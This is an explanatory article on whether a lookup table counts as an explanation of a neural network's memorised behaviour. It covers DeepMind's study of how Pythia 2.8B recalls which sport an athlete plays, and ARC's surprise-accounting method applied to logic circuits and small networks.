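# Memorisation as an explanation of neural network behaviour: lookup tables and compact algorithms

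## Tables, rules and what counts as explaining a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training runs the network on examples, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The trained network often works very well, but its weights are millions or billions of numbers that nobody can understand just by reading them. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out from the weights how a network gets from its input to its output.

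Researchers have found short, sensible procedures inside some small networks, but much of what a large language model does looks different. A model can usually give a famous physicist's date of birth, though no rule leads from the name to the date. It must have memorised the date, storing it somewhere in its weights along with many similar facts. If these facts have no pattern behind them, it is unclear what is left to explain once someone has listed them.

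### Two ways to write down a function

A lookup table describes a function by listing every input with its output, and contains no rule. Every function on a finite set of inputs has one. Similarly, the *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) point out that, for any finite set, a program can decide whether something belongs to the set by storing the whole list of members and checking against it.

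A compact algorithm is a procedure that gives the same outputs as a table but takes far fewer bits (yes-or-no choices) to write down. Many functions can be described either way, and chip designers often choose between the two. To multiply an input by a fixed number, a circuit can carry out the multiplication, or it can store the answer for each possible input and look up the right one, as *Lossless Compression of Lookup Tables for Hardware Applications* (2026) describes. A table doubles in length with every extra bit of input, and designers usually stop at 12 bits, or 4,096 rows. Some recent designs replace a neuron, or a small piece of a neural network, with a table of its inputs and outputs.

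In *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Yetman contrasts retrieving an output, as a table does, with generating it, as a rule does. A table and a rule can agree on every entry in the table but differ on inputs outside it. In Yetman's example, a multiplication table running from 1×1 to 12×12 has no answer for 13×12, but someone who can multiply can work it out.

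### Birth dates and weekdays

Two examples will recur throughout. The bit counts for both are this reference's own arithmetic.

The first example is the function from a person to their date of birth. Picking one of N equally likely items takes log2 N bits, since each bit halves the number of candidates. There are 36,525 days from 1 January 1901 to 31 December 2000, so one date in that century takes log2 36,525, or about 15.16 bits. For 10,000 people whose dates are independent and evenly spread over the century, the dates take about 151,600 bits, or 19 kilobytes. This excludes the column of names, which would take more space.

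Real birth dates are somewhat predictable from names, because first names go in and out of fashion and a name can make some decades likelier than others. But even if a name always identified the right decade, it would save only log2 10, or about 3.3 bits per person, and leave nearly 12 bits to store.

Now take the function from a date to a day of the week, over the same century. The table has 36,525 rows, and each row holds one of seven names, which costs log2 7 or about 2.81 bits. The total is about 102,500 bits. Here, though, a rule of a few lines gives every entry:

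1. Count the days from 1 January 1901, a Tuesday, to the date in question. (Allow 365 days for each full year, one more for every fourth year, and the usual lengths for the months.)
2. Divide by seven and keep the remainder.
3. Move on that many days from Tuesday.

For 20 July 1969, the day of the first Moon landing, the count is 25,037 days. Dividing by seven leaves a remainder of 5, and five days after Tuesday is Sunday, which is correct. A program for this might be 300 characters long, or 2,400 bits at eight bits a character, which is less than a fortieth of the size of the table. Extending the range to 400 years increases the table to about 410,000 bits but adds just one line to the program, to handle the century years that are not leap years.

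The two tables are roughly the same size, so a reader can't tell from their length that one follows a rule and the other, as far as anyone knows, does not.

### Why most tables have no short rule

A counting argument shows that if the birth dates really are random, even a clever person is very unlikely to find a rule for them.

There are 2^n tables that take n bits to write out. Shortening one by k bits or more requires a description of at most n−k bits. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k) = 2^(n−k+1) − 1 such descriptions, including the empty one, and each can stand for at most one table. The share of tables that can be shortened by k bits or more is therefore less than 2^(n−k+1)/2^n, or one in 2^(k−1).

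The share of tables that allow a given saving falls rapidly as the saving grows. Fewer than one table in 1,024 allows a saving of 11 bits. Fewer than one in 2^1515, a number with 457 digits, allows a saving of one per cent of the 151,600 bits of birth dates, or about 1,516 bits. The choice of description language hardly matters, because a translator from one programming language to another has a fixed length, and switching languages changes the totals by no more than that length.

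The argument applies to random tables collectively but gives no way to check a particular one. We know that the weekday table is one of the rare exceptions because we have its rule. It has been proved that no program can compute the length of the shortest description for every table. Failing to find a rule does little to establish that none exists, so it is more careful to say that birth dates have no *known* rule.

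The computer scientist Thomas Seiller extends the same reasoning from tables to programs, including neural networks. In *Mathematical Informatics*, Seiller (2026) proposes that a program of size n has a succinct algorithm if it implements an algorithm of size at most f(n), where f grows more slowly than n. Under this definition, the proportion of programs with a succinct algorithm shrinks towards zero as n increases. Seiller concludes that the complete list of a network's matrices, even if it is called an algorithm, is not "algorithmically informative", because it specifies the computation without describing it at a level that anyone could understand or communicate.

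It is less clear how far this applies to real networks. The proposition counts all programs of a given size equally, whereas training selects weights that do well on data. When the data follow a rule, a network that has found the rule will do well. The proposition is still a reason not to assume by default that a network contains a compact algorithm, so anyone who claims that it does has to show it.

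### The parts of a language model

A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. Attention layers carry information between positions, so the vector at "Curie" can reflect the "Marie" before it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token that could come next.

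The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers sit between the attention layers and process each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinearity to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Leaving out constant terms, it computes W₂σ(W₁x), where x is the incoming vector and σ is the nonlinearity, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Each entry in the middle vector is a neuron. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, applies the nonlinearity, and contributes to the output in proportion to the result. Without the nonlinearity, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the layer could only output weighted sums of its inputs.

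A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its internal activity, such as "this text is in French" or "this name belongs to an athlete". Networks often store more features or facts than they have neurons by giving each one a pattern spread over many neurons, instead of a neuron of its own. This is called superposition. It is possible because a space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles, but for far more at nearly right angles. The small overlaps between these directions cause interference. Yetman cites work by Henighan and colleagues (2023) in which networks held individual training examples in superposition, and not only general features. If so, a lookup table stored in a network may be hard to recognise, because its entries may overlap across the same neurons.

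A circuit describes a network as a graph of simple operations on interpretable intermediate quantities. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) give a small example of what researchers hope for in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 tiny transformers, with one attention layer and no MLP layer, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. A lookup table for this task has 64^4 rows, nearly 16.8 million, while the circuit has two steps. One part of the network directs attention towards larger numbers, giving each number roughly 3.4 times as much as the one just below it, and another part copies to the output whichever number receives the most attention.

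The networks averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy, so a typical one gets about 13,000 rows wrong. A full table of the network's behaviour would include those errors, but the rule "output the largest" leaves them out. An explanation of the task can therefore differ from an explanation of the network, even when the rule is this simple.

In a series of posts on how language models recall facts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team defines a pure memorisation task as one in which examples already seen don't help with a new one, except by showing how common each answer is overall. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers, for instance, is little help in naming Donovan Mitchell's team. In a generalisation task, the examples support rules that carry over to new cases. A learner who had studied the weekdays for half the dates in a century could work out the rest.

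Many tasks fall between those that need a lookup table and those that a compact algorithm can solve. The DeepMind team calls them memorisation with rules of thumb. Their example is English plurals, where adding an "s" works most of the time but "children" has to be learned separately.

A task that can be written as a table is not necessarily one of memorisation. The DeepMind team points out that anyone can restrict a problem to a finite set of inputs. Reading handwritten digits, for instance, can be reduced to labelling the 70,000 images in MNIST, a standard collection. A table with 70,000 rows would cover that task, but networks still learn to read digits they have never seen.

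### Where the views part

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on the philosophy of science to describe what makes an explanation good. They say good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them. They score accuracy (how probable the explanation makes the data) separately from simplicity, and one of their measures of simplicity is length in bits. They also hold that an explanation of a network's mechanism has to trace each step of the causal chain from the cause to the behaviour.

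By these standards, the weekday table does badly. It is perfectly accurate, but the calendar rule is equally accurate, is a fortieth of the length, and also works for dates outside the century. Nobody in this dispute would defend the table in that case. The birth-date table is also perfectly accurate and very long, but it has no known alternative to compare it with. It lists only inputs and outputs, without the causal steps between them.

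The field is divided over whether a complete list of inputs and outputs explains a network's behaviour when nobody can find a shorter description. This question concerns narrow tasks. A table for a whole language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context length of 1,000 would have about 10^4699 rows, and nobody proposes that as an explanation.

The team at Google DeepMind argues that pure memorisation has no explanation beyond the lookup table, because the network's intermediate states break down only into microfeatures (properties of one example or a few closely related ones) and have no broader meaning that a circuit could use.

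The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, takes a more conditional view. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* treats a table as a good enough explanation if no other explanation does better at surprise accounting. This method adds up, in bits, what an explanation assumes and what it leaves unexplained, and a lower total is better.

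Others would say that a table records behaviour without explaining it, even when the table is hard to shorten. Gross and colleagues' work on picking the largest number gives this view some support. They note that running a network on every possible input treats it as a black box, and they found that shorter proofs of its accuracy seemed both to need and to provide more understanding of the mechanism. On this view, if a network gives 10,000 birth dates correctly, a list of those dates leaves out how the network gets from each name to the right date.

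## The view that memorised facts have no explanation beyond the table

The best case for this view comes from *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried hard to work out, neuron by neuron, how a language model recalls facts. The team found the layers that look up the facts but could not explain how the neurons in those layers do it. It then asked whether any explanation beyond a lookup table existed.

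### Recalling the sports of 1,500 athletes

The team studied Pythia 2.8B, an openly available language model with 2.8 billion weights and 32 layers. The model had to complete sentences such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with baseball, basketball or (American) football. Each prompt began with a worked example about Tiger Woods and golf, which indicated that the answer should be a sport without favouring any of the three.

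Athletes suited the purpose because many share a first name or a surname, so one name alone is usually not enough to identify the sport. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that is no reason to think someone called Michael Duncan does. The model has to combine the two names and then recall something about that person, which is close to pure memorisation.

Google DeepMind started with several thousand athletes and kept the 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 per cent. If the model guessed at random among the three sports for 1,000 athletes it had never learned about, it would be right for about 333 of them. The threshold was meant to exclude most of these lucky guesses, but the selection still includes some.

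The team used ablation to find where the recall happens. They replaced the output of one part of the network with an average, or with its output on a different prompt, and checked how much worse the answer became. The recall has three stages. Counting layers from zero, attention in layers 0 and 1 gathers the parts of the name at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn this into a vector from which one weighted sum per sport is enough to pick the right sport. Much later, a few attention heads (separate units within an attention layer), above all one in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the sentence, where the model gives its answer.

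The team then removed as much of the network as it could. The full model scored 100 per cent, because the team had selected only athletes it got right. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a fixed weighted sum derived from that one attention head, accuracy fell to 98 per cent. With the attention layers from layer 2 onwards and the text before the name removed, accuracy was 94 per cent if enough MLP layers remained, and 85 per cent if they stopped at layer 6.

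For two-token names, the input to these layers could be simply the sum of one vector for the first name and another for the surname. That left a stack of five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons in all, that took this sum and returned one of three sports. The stack was right about 86 per cent of the time on a filtered set of names. The remaining problem was to explain how its neurons get from the sum to the sport.

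### Single-step detokenisation

A single neuron can recognise a full name by performing a logical AND. Let a be 1 if the first name is Michael and b be 1 if the surname is Jordan, with both 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes a + b − 1 and replaces negative results with zero outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for any other name.

Having one neuron per athlete would be easy to interpret but would waste neurons. The team's first hypothesis, single-step detokenisation, needs fewer because each neuron responds to many athletes and each athlete activates many neurons. A neuron that responds to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan will also respond to Tim Jordan. But every athlete activates a different set of neurons, so the contributions to the right answer add up while the mistakes mostly cancel. Each neuron goes directly from the name to the facts about that person, so a single layer could be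 enough.

Google DeepMind ran several tests of whether the five layers work side by side. If they did, cutting the connections between them should do little harm. The team replaced what each layer passes to each later layer with its average, and performance dropped significantly, especially for connections leaving layer 2. This result alone is weak evidence that the layers divide the work, because layer 2 might make the same fixed change to every name, such as doubling the surname's vector, and later layers might rely on that change.

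A second test used nine facts the model could recall about Michael Jordan. If neurons detect the name and then supply everything about the person, the same neurons should matter for every fact. The team ablated the neurons one at a time and compared the effects across facts. There was almost no correlation, except between the year he entered the NBA (1984) and a year he played at the Olympics (1992).

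The last test measured where the AND takes place. For any quantity f inside the network, the team calculated

f(Michael Jordan) − f(other first name, Jordan) − f(Michael, other surname) + f(neither),

averaging over the other names. A perfect AND gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A quantity that simply adds a response to "Michael" and a response to "Jordan" gives 0, and an OR gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Under single-step detokenisation, the neurons that feed the final readout should produce this excess themselves, at their own nonlinearity. The median share they produced was about 23 per cent, so most of the combining had already happened in earlier layers. The team warns that this experiment involved many subjective choices, although the result held up when they varied them.

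The three results together rule out the simple version of the hypothesis fairly convincingly. The layers build on one another, and different facts about the same man depend on different neurons.

### Hash and lookup

The second hypothesis starts from a limit on neurons that only add their inputs. Such a neuron cannot respond to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, the basketball players, without also responding to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. Suppose it receives m for Michael, j for Jordan, t for Tim and d for Duncan, and responds when the total for a name exceeds some threshold θ. If it responds to both players, then m + j > θ and t + d > θ. Adding these and regrouping gives (m + d) + (t + j) > 2θ, so at least one of m + d and t + j must also exceed θ.

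A network could avoid this by scrambling the sum first. Under the hash-and-lookup hypothesis, the early layers turn each full name into a vector nearly at right angles to the vector for every other name, including names that share a word with it. This resembles a hash function in computing, which gives random-looking outputs even for similar inputs. Later layers match the scrambled vectors to stored facts. The scrambling would contain no facts, so it should work equally well for famous people and for names the model has never seen.

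The strict version of the hypothesis is false too. To find where scrambling ends and lookup begins, Google DeepMind trained a probe after each layer, a simple classifier that predicts a given piece of information from the network's internal vectors. The probe's accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5, whereas pure scrambling would have kept it at chance until the lookup started. Known names also produced larger outputs than unknown ones as early as MLP layer 1, before the lookup layers.

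A looser version may be partly right. If a layer's output for a name were the sum of separate contributions from its two halves, its average output for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would equal its average output for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The team measured the gap on a scale from 0, for equal averages, to 1, for swapped names that look no more similar than arbitrary unknown names. Most layers scored 0.6 to 0.7, while layers with randomly shuffled weights scored only 0.2 to 0.4, so training seems to have increased the scrambling. This doesn't show that scrambling is the layers' main function.

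The team also found one neuron, in layer 5, that behaved like part of a lookup. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it responded more strongly to the baseball player about 89 per cent of the time. Replacing its output with an average raised the model's loss (the error that training reduces) on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron was partly amplifying a baseball signal already present in its input, but when the team removed that signal, it still responded more strongly to the baseball player 83 per cent of the time.

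Even this neuron had no single meaning. On Wikipedia text, it responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader of the Google DeepMind post suggested that the second response could mean "not American football", because the neuron also lowers the score for that sport.

A further test shows how hard it is to rule out the looser version. The team removed from each athlete's vector the part that lay in the span of the other athletes' vectors, then checked whether the baseball neuron still worked on the remainder. It ranked about 60 per cent of pairs correctly, against 50 for chance. Either account would fit this result. The neuron could be using information about individual people, as it first appeared, but the team later realised that, with noisy vectors, the procedure could also leave behind some of a shared "plays baseball" signal.

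The task was also small relative to the layers studied. Recording which of three sports an athlete plays takes at most log2 3, or about 1.58 bits, so 1,500 athletes take fewer than 2,400 bits, while the five layers contain roughly 256 million weights. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness, and expect that the model stores more than 50,000 facts in total. An experiment on 1,500 of them covers a small part of what those neurons do, and some structure might only show up across many kinds of fact.

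### The argument from microfeatures

After six or seven months of full-time work, the Google DeepMind team stopped looking for the mechanism and asked what a successful explanation would have had to contain. To answer this, it distinguished microfeatures, such as "is Michael Jordan", from macrofeatures, which are true of many examples and could support a general rule if they are relevant to the answer. It compared microfeatures to describing a gas by the position and velocity of every molecule, and macrofeatures to describing it by its pressure and temperature.

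On this view, no macrofeature available to the network helps with the answer in a pure memorisation task. If one did, a learner could use it to make better guesses about new cases, and the task would no longer be pure memorisation. So whatever the network computes between the name and the answer must be either a macrofeature irrelevant to the answer, such as "first name is George" (which Pythia does carry through these layers), or a mixture of microfeatures with no simpler meaning. A circuit needs intermediate quantities that a person can interpret, and neither kind provides any that explain the answer. The only circuit left treats the whole network as one step and lists each input with its output, which is the lookup table.

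In an invented example of these mixtures, a network with three neurons has memorised whether each of four people was born on an odd or even day of the month. A positive output means odd and a negative one means even. The first three rows give each neuron's activity for each person, and the output is neuron 1's activity minus neuron 2's plus neuron 3's.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
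| Neuron 1 (weight +1) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 (weight −1) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron 3 (weight +1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Output | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

The network answers "odd" for Ana and Cleo and "even" for Ben and Dev. Neuron 1 is exactly 3 × "is Ana" + 1 × "is Ben" + 1 × "is Dev". This restates the neuron's row of the table, and nothing about Ana, Ben and Dev explains why they are grouped together. No single neuron separates the odd days from the even ones. Training has produced three rows that give the correct sign in every column only when they are added with their weights. A network that gives full dates would have one such sum for each possible part of the answer, and many more columns.

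Efficiency is another reason to expect this kind of mess. Nanda and colleagues accept that a network could store facts readably, with one neuron for each person. But that would use up neurons quickly, and nothing in training favours a readable arrangement over the many dense ones that give the same answers. When a task has a rule, the network can learn it during training, and researchers may then be able to find the rule's parts inside the network.

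The team also studied much simpler networks, with one or two MLP layers, that had to memorise random yes-or-no labels for pairs of whole numbers. They found these networks no easier to interpret than Pythia. This is useful support because the researchers knew that the labels followed no rule, whereas athletes' names might carry hints. But the series gives no detailed results. The researchers told a reader that they had left them out because they were all negative, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the search was.

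### What the argument leaves open

A table can describe any neuron, whatever the network does, as long as the set of inputs is finite. Google DeepMind makes this point with the example of a neuron in an image classifier that detects a vertical edge on the left of a picture. A list of the neuron's activity on every image would be exact, but "detects a vertical edge" is a far more useful description.

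A network that gives days of the week might contain a neuron whose activity depends only on the remainder after dividing the day count by seven. A table of its activity over the twentieth century would have 36,525 entries, but the remainder rule and seven activity values would give the same information. So the fact that a table fits the birthday network does little to show that no better description exists. The argument depends on the further claim that a pure memorisation task allows none.

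The claim is nearly true by definition for the task itself. But a network can implement a table in many ways, and the way it does so may have a short description even if the table has none. The team suggests that the network may work like bagging, a technique that adds up the votes of many weak classifiers. Each neuron would then be a weak, largely independent classifier, and deleting a few should make the network slightly less reliable for everyone. In a network with one neuron per person, deleting a few would instead remove the facts about particular people. Both networks could implement the same list of names and dates, so a correct account of how the neurons are organised would add information that the list lacks.

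The team has two practical replies. Researchers have no efficient way to search through hypotheses of this sort, and rejecting one leaves close variants that could still be true, as happened with hash and lookup. It is also unclear how such an account would be useful if the intermediate states still meant nothing. Both are good reasons to work on something else, but neither shows that the structure is absent.

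The experiments showed some structure that a table omits. The first two layers combine the parts of the name, and the next few perform the lookup, breaking up the sum of those parts as they do so. *Understanding memorization via loss curvature*, a later study by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that memorised material also tends to occupy particular directions in the space of possible weights. Moving the weights along these directions changes the loss on very few examples, whereas moving them along the directions that hold shared mechanisms affects many. People who build fact-storing networks by hand also know how those networks are organised, because they chose the organisation.

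The baseball neuron looks like a harder case for the argument, since it sits in the middle of the lookup and has at least a rough meaning, but the team can accommodate it. Each layer adds its result to a running total, so a partial total will often be a noisy version of the final answer. "Plays baseball" is the answer itself, or an early version of it, rather than a clue from which the network could have worked the answer out. The argument therefore allows meaningful states inside the lookup as long as they stand for parts of the name or early versions of the answer, but it excludes other meaningful steps between the name and the answer.

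Whether a feature counts as a microfeature or a macrofeature also depends on the inputs being considered. Google DeepMind uses "is Michael Jordan" as its example of a microfeature, but LawrenceC, a commenter on the series, called it a macrofeature. Both descriptions are reasonable. The feature is true of only one row in a list of 1,500 athletes, but it is true of many passages in the model's training text and helps predict words in all of them. A feature can therefore be useless for generalising on the narrow task and still be useful for the model to represent. This doesn't provide a general rule for predicting an athlete's sport, but it limits the claim of "no relevant macrofeatures" to a chosen task and its inputs. The claim may not hold for the model as a whole.

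### Facts that are only partly arbitrary

Few real facts fit the definition of pure memorisation exactly, and the facts about which sport each athlete plays did not. In the lookup experiments, a probe given only the sum of the two name vectors got the sport right about half the time, compared with a third by chance. Some surnames belong to one famous player, and a name's cultural origin can make some sports likelier than others. Google DeepMind argues that such hints give much lower accuracy than the model reached, so it disregards them for practical purposes.

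Tasks like this are memorisation with rules of thumb, and so is forming English plurals. The team also includes in this category pairs of facts that are each hard to predict but are correlated with each other. In one of its illustrations, each point on a plane has a colour and a shape. Neither can be predicted from the point's position, but blue points are nearly always circles and red points are nearly always crosses. A network could store the colour and shape together using less capacity than it would need to store them separately.

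Rules of thumb also let a network store less about birth dates. Basketball players usually turn professional at around twenty, so a network that has stored a player's first professional year needs only a small correction to give his year of birth. It still has to store the day and the month. Relevant macrofeatures exist in such cases, and researchers can reasonably look for them in the network. The argument then applies only to the information that the rules of thumb don't supply. Good rules could supply much of the information about which of three sports a person plays, but the network would still have to store most of the information in an exact date of birth.

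### Objections and a later verdict

Several readers questioned the work in comments on the opening post by Nanda and colleagues, and some of the exchanges are relevant to how much the failure should count.

One reader asked whether the five layers might all do the same computation, each with a different arrangement of overlapping features, so that the model's confidence increases from layer to layer. If so, the team would have missed a fairly simple structure. Neel Nanda, who led the research, replied that the layers do not seem to work in parallel, since breaking the connections between them damages the result.

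Roger Dearnaley proposed retraining only the lookup layers so that one athlete's sport changes, penalising every other change to the weights, and seeing which weights move. Repeating this for many athletes might show how widely the model spreads each fact, and help to distinguish hashing from bagging. Nanda doubted that it would work, because ROME, an earlier method for editing facts, had turned out to insert a stronger new fact that overrode the old one without removing it. He said that, in general, a change in behaviour doesn't reveal whether training has rewritten the original fact or added something elsewhere that cancels it. His objection leaves open how widely the model spreads each fact.

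LawrenceC broadly agreed with the team and offered a purer example of memorisation than facts about athletes. Some language models can reproduce canary strings, which are random sequences that people place in documents to check later whether a model has trained on them. A random string has no macrofeatures. LawrenceC hoped that no interesting reasoning depends heavily on this kind of memorisation, which would let researchers study how a model uses a fact without knowing how it retrieved it. The team similarly recommends treating the lookup as a closed component and concentrating on its output.

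Another objection is that the team lacked the right tools. It did most of the work before sparse autoencoders became popular. These are networks trained to express an internal vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set, and they often find interpretable features where individual neurons aren't interpretable. Nanda and colleagues say they would probably try them if they started again, but doubt they would solve this problem. A large enough autoencoder might find a feature for "is Michael Jordan", and others for his first name and his sport. Researchers would have a better list of what the network represents, but would still not know how thousands of neurons together turn the name into the sport.

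The researchers' best guess is that there is no further structure, but they write that they are "nowhere near the point where we can confidently rule it out". They had tested two main hypotheses, which Nanda chose largely by intuition, on one type of fact in one model.

About a year later, Nanda reviewed the project. He still thought it had been a good idea to try. He ranked its circuit analysis among the studies of factual recall he trusted most, though he admitted he was biased. He also said it had taken much longer than it should have and that little later work had built on it. He called the results fairly negative and concluded that this kind of problem is "cursed". He now preferred other approaches, such as transcoders, which approximate an MLP layer using units that are easier to interpret.

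## The view that a table is valid when nothing shorter exists

The researchers at Google DeepMind stopped work on the athletes without knowing whether a better search would have found an explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts a table as long as no other explanation does better at surprise accounting. It also proposes deciding when to stop looking for another explanation by comparing the current one's score with how much optimisation it took to produce the behaviour in training.

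### Surprise accounting

The surprise of an event with probability p is log2(1/p) bits. A coin that lands heads gives 1 bit of surprise, and an event with a chance of 1 in 1,024 gives 10. A good explanation makes a network's behaviour less surprising than it was before. But anyone could achieve that by assuming a great deal, so ARC charges for the assumptions too:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

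The surprise of the explanation measures how many things had to be true of this network for the explanation to fit, when they might just as well have been false. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still is to someone who knows the explanation. ARC compares the first to the length of a proof and the second to the tightness of the bound it proves. The two surprises have the advantage that both are measured in bits, so they can be added.

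### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC illustrates the method with a small logic circuit that has eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The top half uses seven gates to combine the inputs in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one value is left. Each gate is either AND, which outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, or OR, which outputs TRUE if at least one is. The bottom half has the same shape and uses the same eight inputs, and one last gate combines the two halves. Some wires have NOT gates, which swap TRUE and FALSE. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs.

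Without an explanation, each of the 2^8 = 256 possible inputs is equally likely to give TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is one bit per input, or 256 bits in total.

The simplest explanation is that the last gate is an OR. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each TRUE now takes log2(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits, to encode, and all 256 take 106.25 bits. Stating the explanation takes 1 more bit, because the gate could equally have been an AND, which brings the total to 107.25 bits.

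The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Every wire into a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, and the last gate's two inputs form another pair, making 15 pairs in total. In each of the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does.

The two halves therefore start from opposite values, a correlation of −1. At each later stage, a pair of corresponding gates preserves the opposition if one is an AND and the other an OR, and on average removes it if both are the same kind. This explanation doesn't include the kinds of gate, so the two cases count as equally likely. The correlation halves at each of three stages, reaching −0.125 at the last gate. This raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, and the remaining surprise falls to 91.17 bits. But the 15 pairs add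 15 bits, so the total is still 107.17.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, which add 7 bits to the explanation. By De Morgan's laws, swapping AND with OR and reversing every input reverses the output, so the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half. One half must therefore output TRUE, so the last gate, an OR, must also output TRUE, which leaves no surprise in the result.

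| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation (bits) | Surprise given the explanation (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The same, plus the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The same, plus the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

By itself, the pattern of NOT gates saves only 0.08 bits, since it takes 15 bits to describe and removes 15.08. Someone who kept only ideas that brought a clear immediate gain might have discarded it and so missed the 23-bit explanation. A search for structure in a network could fail in the same way.

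The 23 bits don't include the arrangement of the top half, which involves 21 yes-or-no choices (seven gates, and 14 wires that might have a NOT). The explanation works whatever those choices were, so it doesn't have to state them. However, the score does depend on which other circuits were possible. ARC counts 1 bit for the OR gate because it assumes AND and OR were the only options and equally likely. If the designer had picked from all 16 possible two-input gates, specifying the OR would have taken 4 bits.

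A lookup table of the circuit lists 256 outputs, each of which turned out to be TRUE when it could have been FALSE. The list takes 256 bits and leaves no surprise, so the total is 256 bits, the same as with no explanation. The table only moves the surprise from the outputs to the explanation. When ARC calls a table "good enough", it means that no explanation with a lower total has been found.

### Knowing when to stop

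Even if one explanation scores better than another, an undiscovered explanation might be better than both. ARC therefore compares an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two amounts match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

Bits of optimisation measure how selective the training process was. If one in 1,024 possible weight settings would have done as well as the one training found, training supplied 10 bits.

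The comparison is easy for the logic circuit because its designer described how it was made. The designer chose the top half at random, copied it with everything reversed, and joined the halves with an OR gate. This fixed 23 otherwise free choices, and a random circuit of this shape would match all 23 about once in 8.4 million tries. The explanation also takes 23 bits, so no shorter one should exist unless the random choices happened to contain a pattern.

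Nobody has such a record for most trained networks, but the size of the weights sets a limit. Weights that take up b bits have 2^b possible settings, so training supplied at most b bits by selecting among them. If an explanation's total surprise exceeds b bits, it must count as separate coincidences some things that training produced together.

This reasoning assumes that a better explanation exists in such cases, which nobody has proved. In a personal overview from 2026, a researcher at ARC calls this assumption the no-coincidence principle: if a behaviour is extremely unlikely according to simple estimates, some structure must be responsible for it.

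### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, in January 2026 to test attempts to understand networks completely. An explanation of one of these networks is a mechanistic estimate, which deduces the network's accuracy from its structure rather than from a sample of its outputs. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise of the estimate is as low as the bits of optimisation.

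The networks that ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and must give the position of the second largest. The smallest network reads only two numbers, x0 and x1, so it just has to give the position of the smaller one. It has two neurons and ten weights, and it is wrong on about one list in 13,000.

Because the network's neurons replace negative values with zero and it adds no constant terms, the plane with axes x0 and x1 divides into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the score for the second position minus the score for the first is a0x0 − a1x1, where a0 and a1 are positive numbers that differ from wedge to wedge. The network picks x1 when this difference is positive.

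Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the line x0 = x1. In these, the network is always right as long as the correct one of a0 and a1 is larger. The line runs through the other two wedges, where a0 and a1 have to be almost equal, or the network will make mistakes when x0 and x1 are close together.

ARC counts 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights linking the neurons is larger or smaller than 1. It counts 4 bits for checking which of a0 and a1 is larger in four of the wedges. It counts another 22 bits for the other two wedges, 11 for each, because a0 and a1 agree there to within one part in 2^11. The total is about 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over, since the predicted error rate is 1 in 2π × 2^11, or about 1 in 13,000.

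ARC appears to count four of these bits twice. In each of the four wedges away from the line, only one neuron is active, and a0 is a1 multiplied by the size of one of the linking weights. Whether that size is greater than 1 therefore determines which of a0 and a1 is larger. Counting these bits once would bring the total to about 36, which doesn't change the conclusion, but the count is clearly still informal.

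ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the optimisation, because training probably had to make a0 and a1 nearly equal. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable claiming a full understanding, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. Ten weights of 32 bits each would set the limit at 320 bits, which is too loose to settle the question.

The explanation is also close to a lookup table. ARC did some initial work to reduce the number of checks, then went through the wedges more or less one by one. It accepts this for six wedges but wouldn't for a much deeper network, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth. If every piece needs at least one check, the total soon exceeds the number of bits in the weights, and so any possible amount of optimisation.

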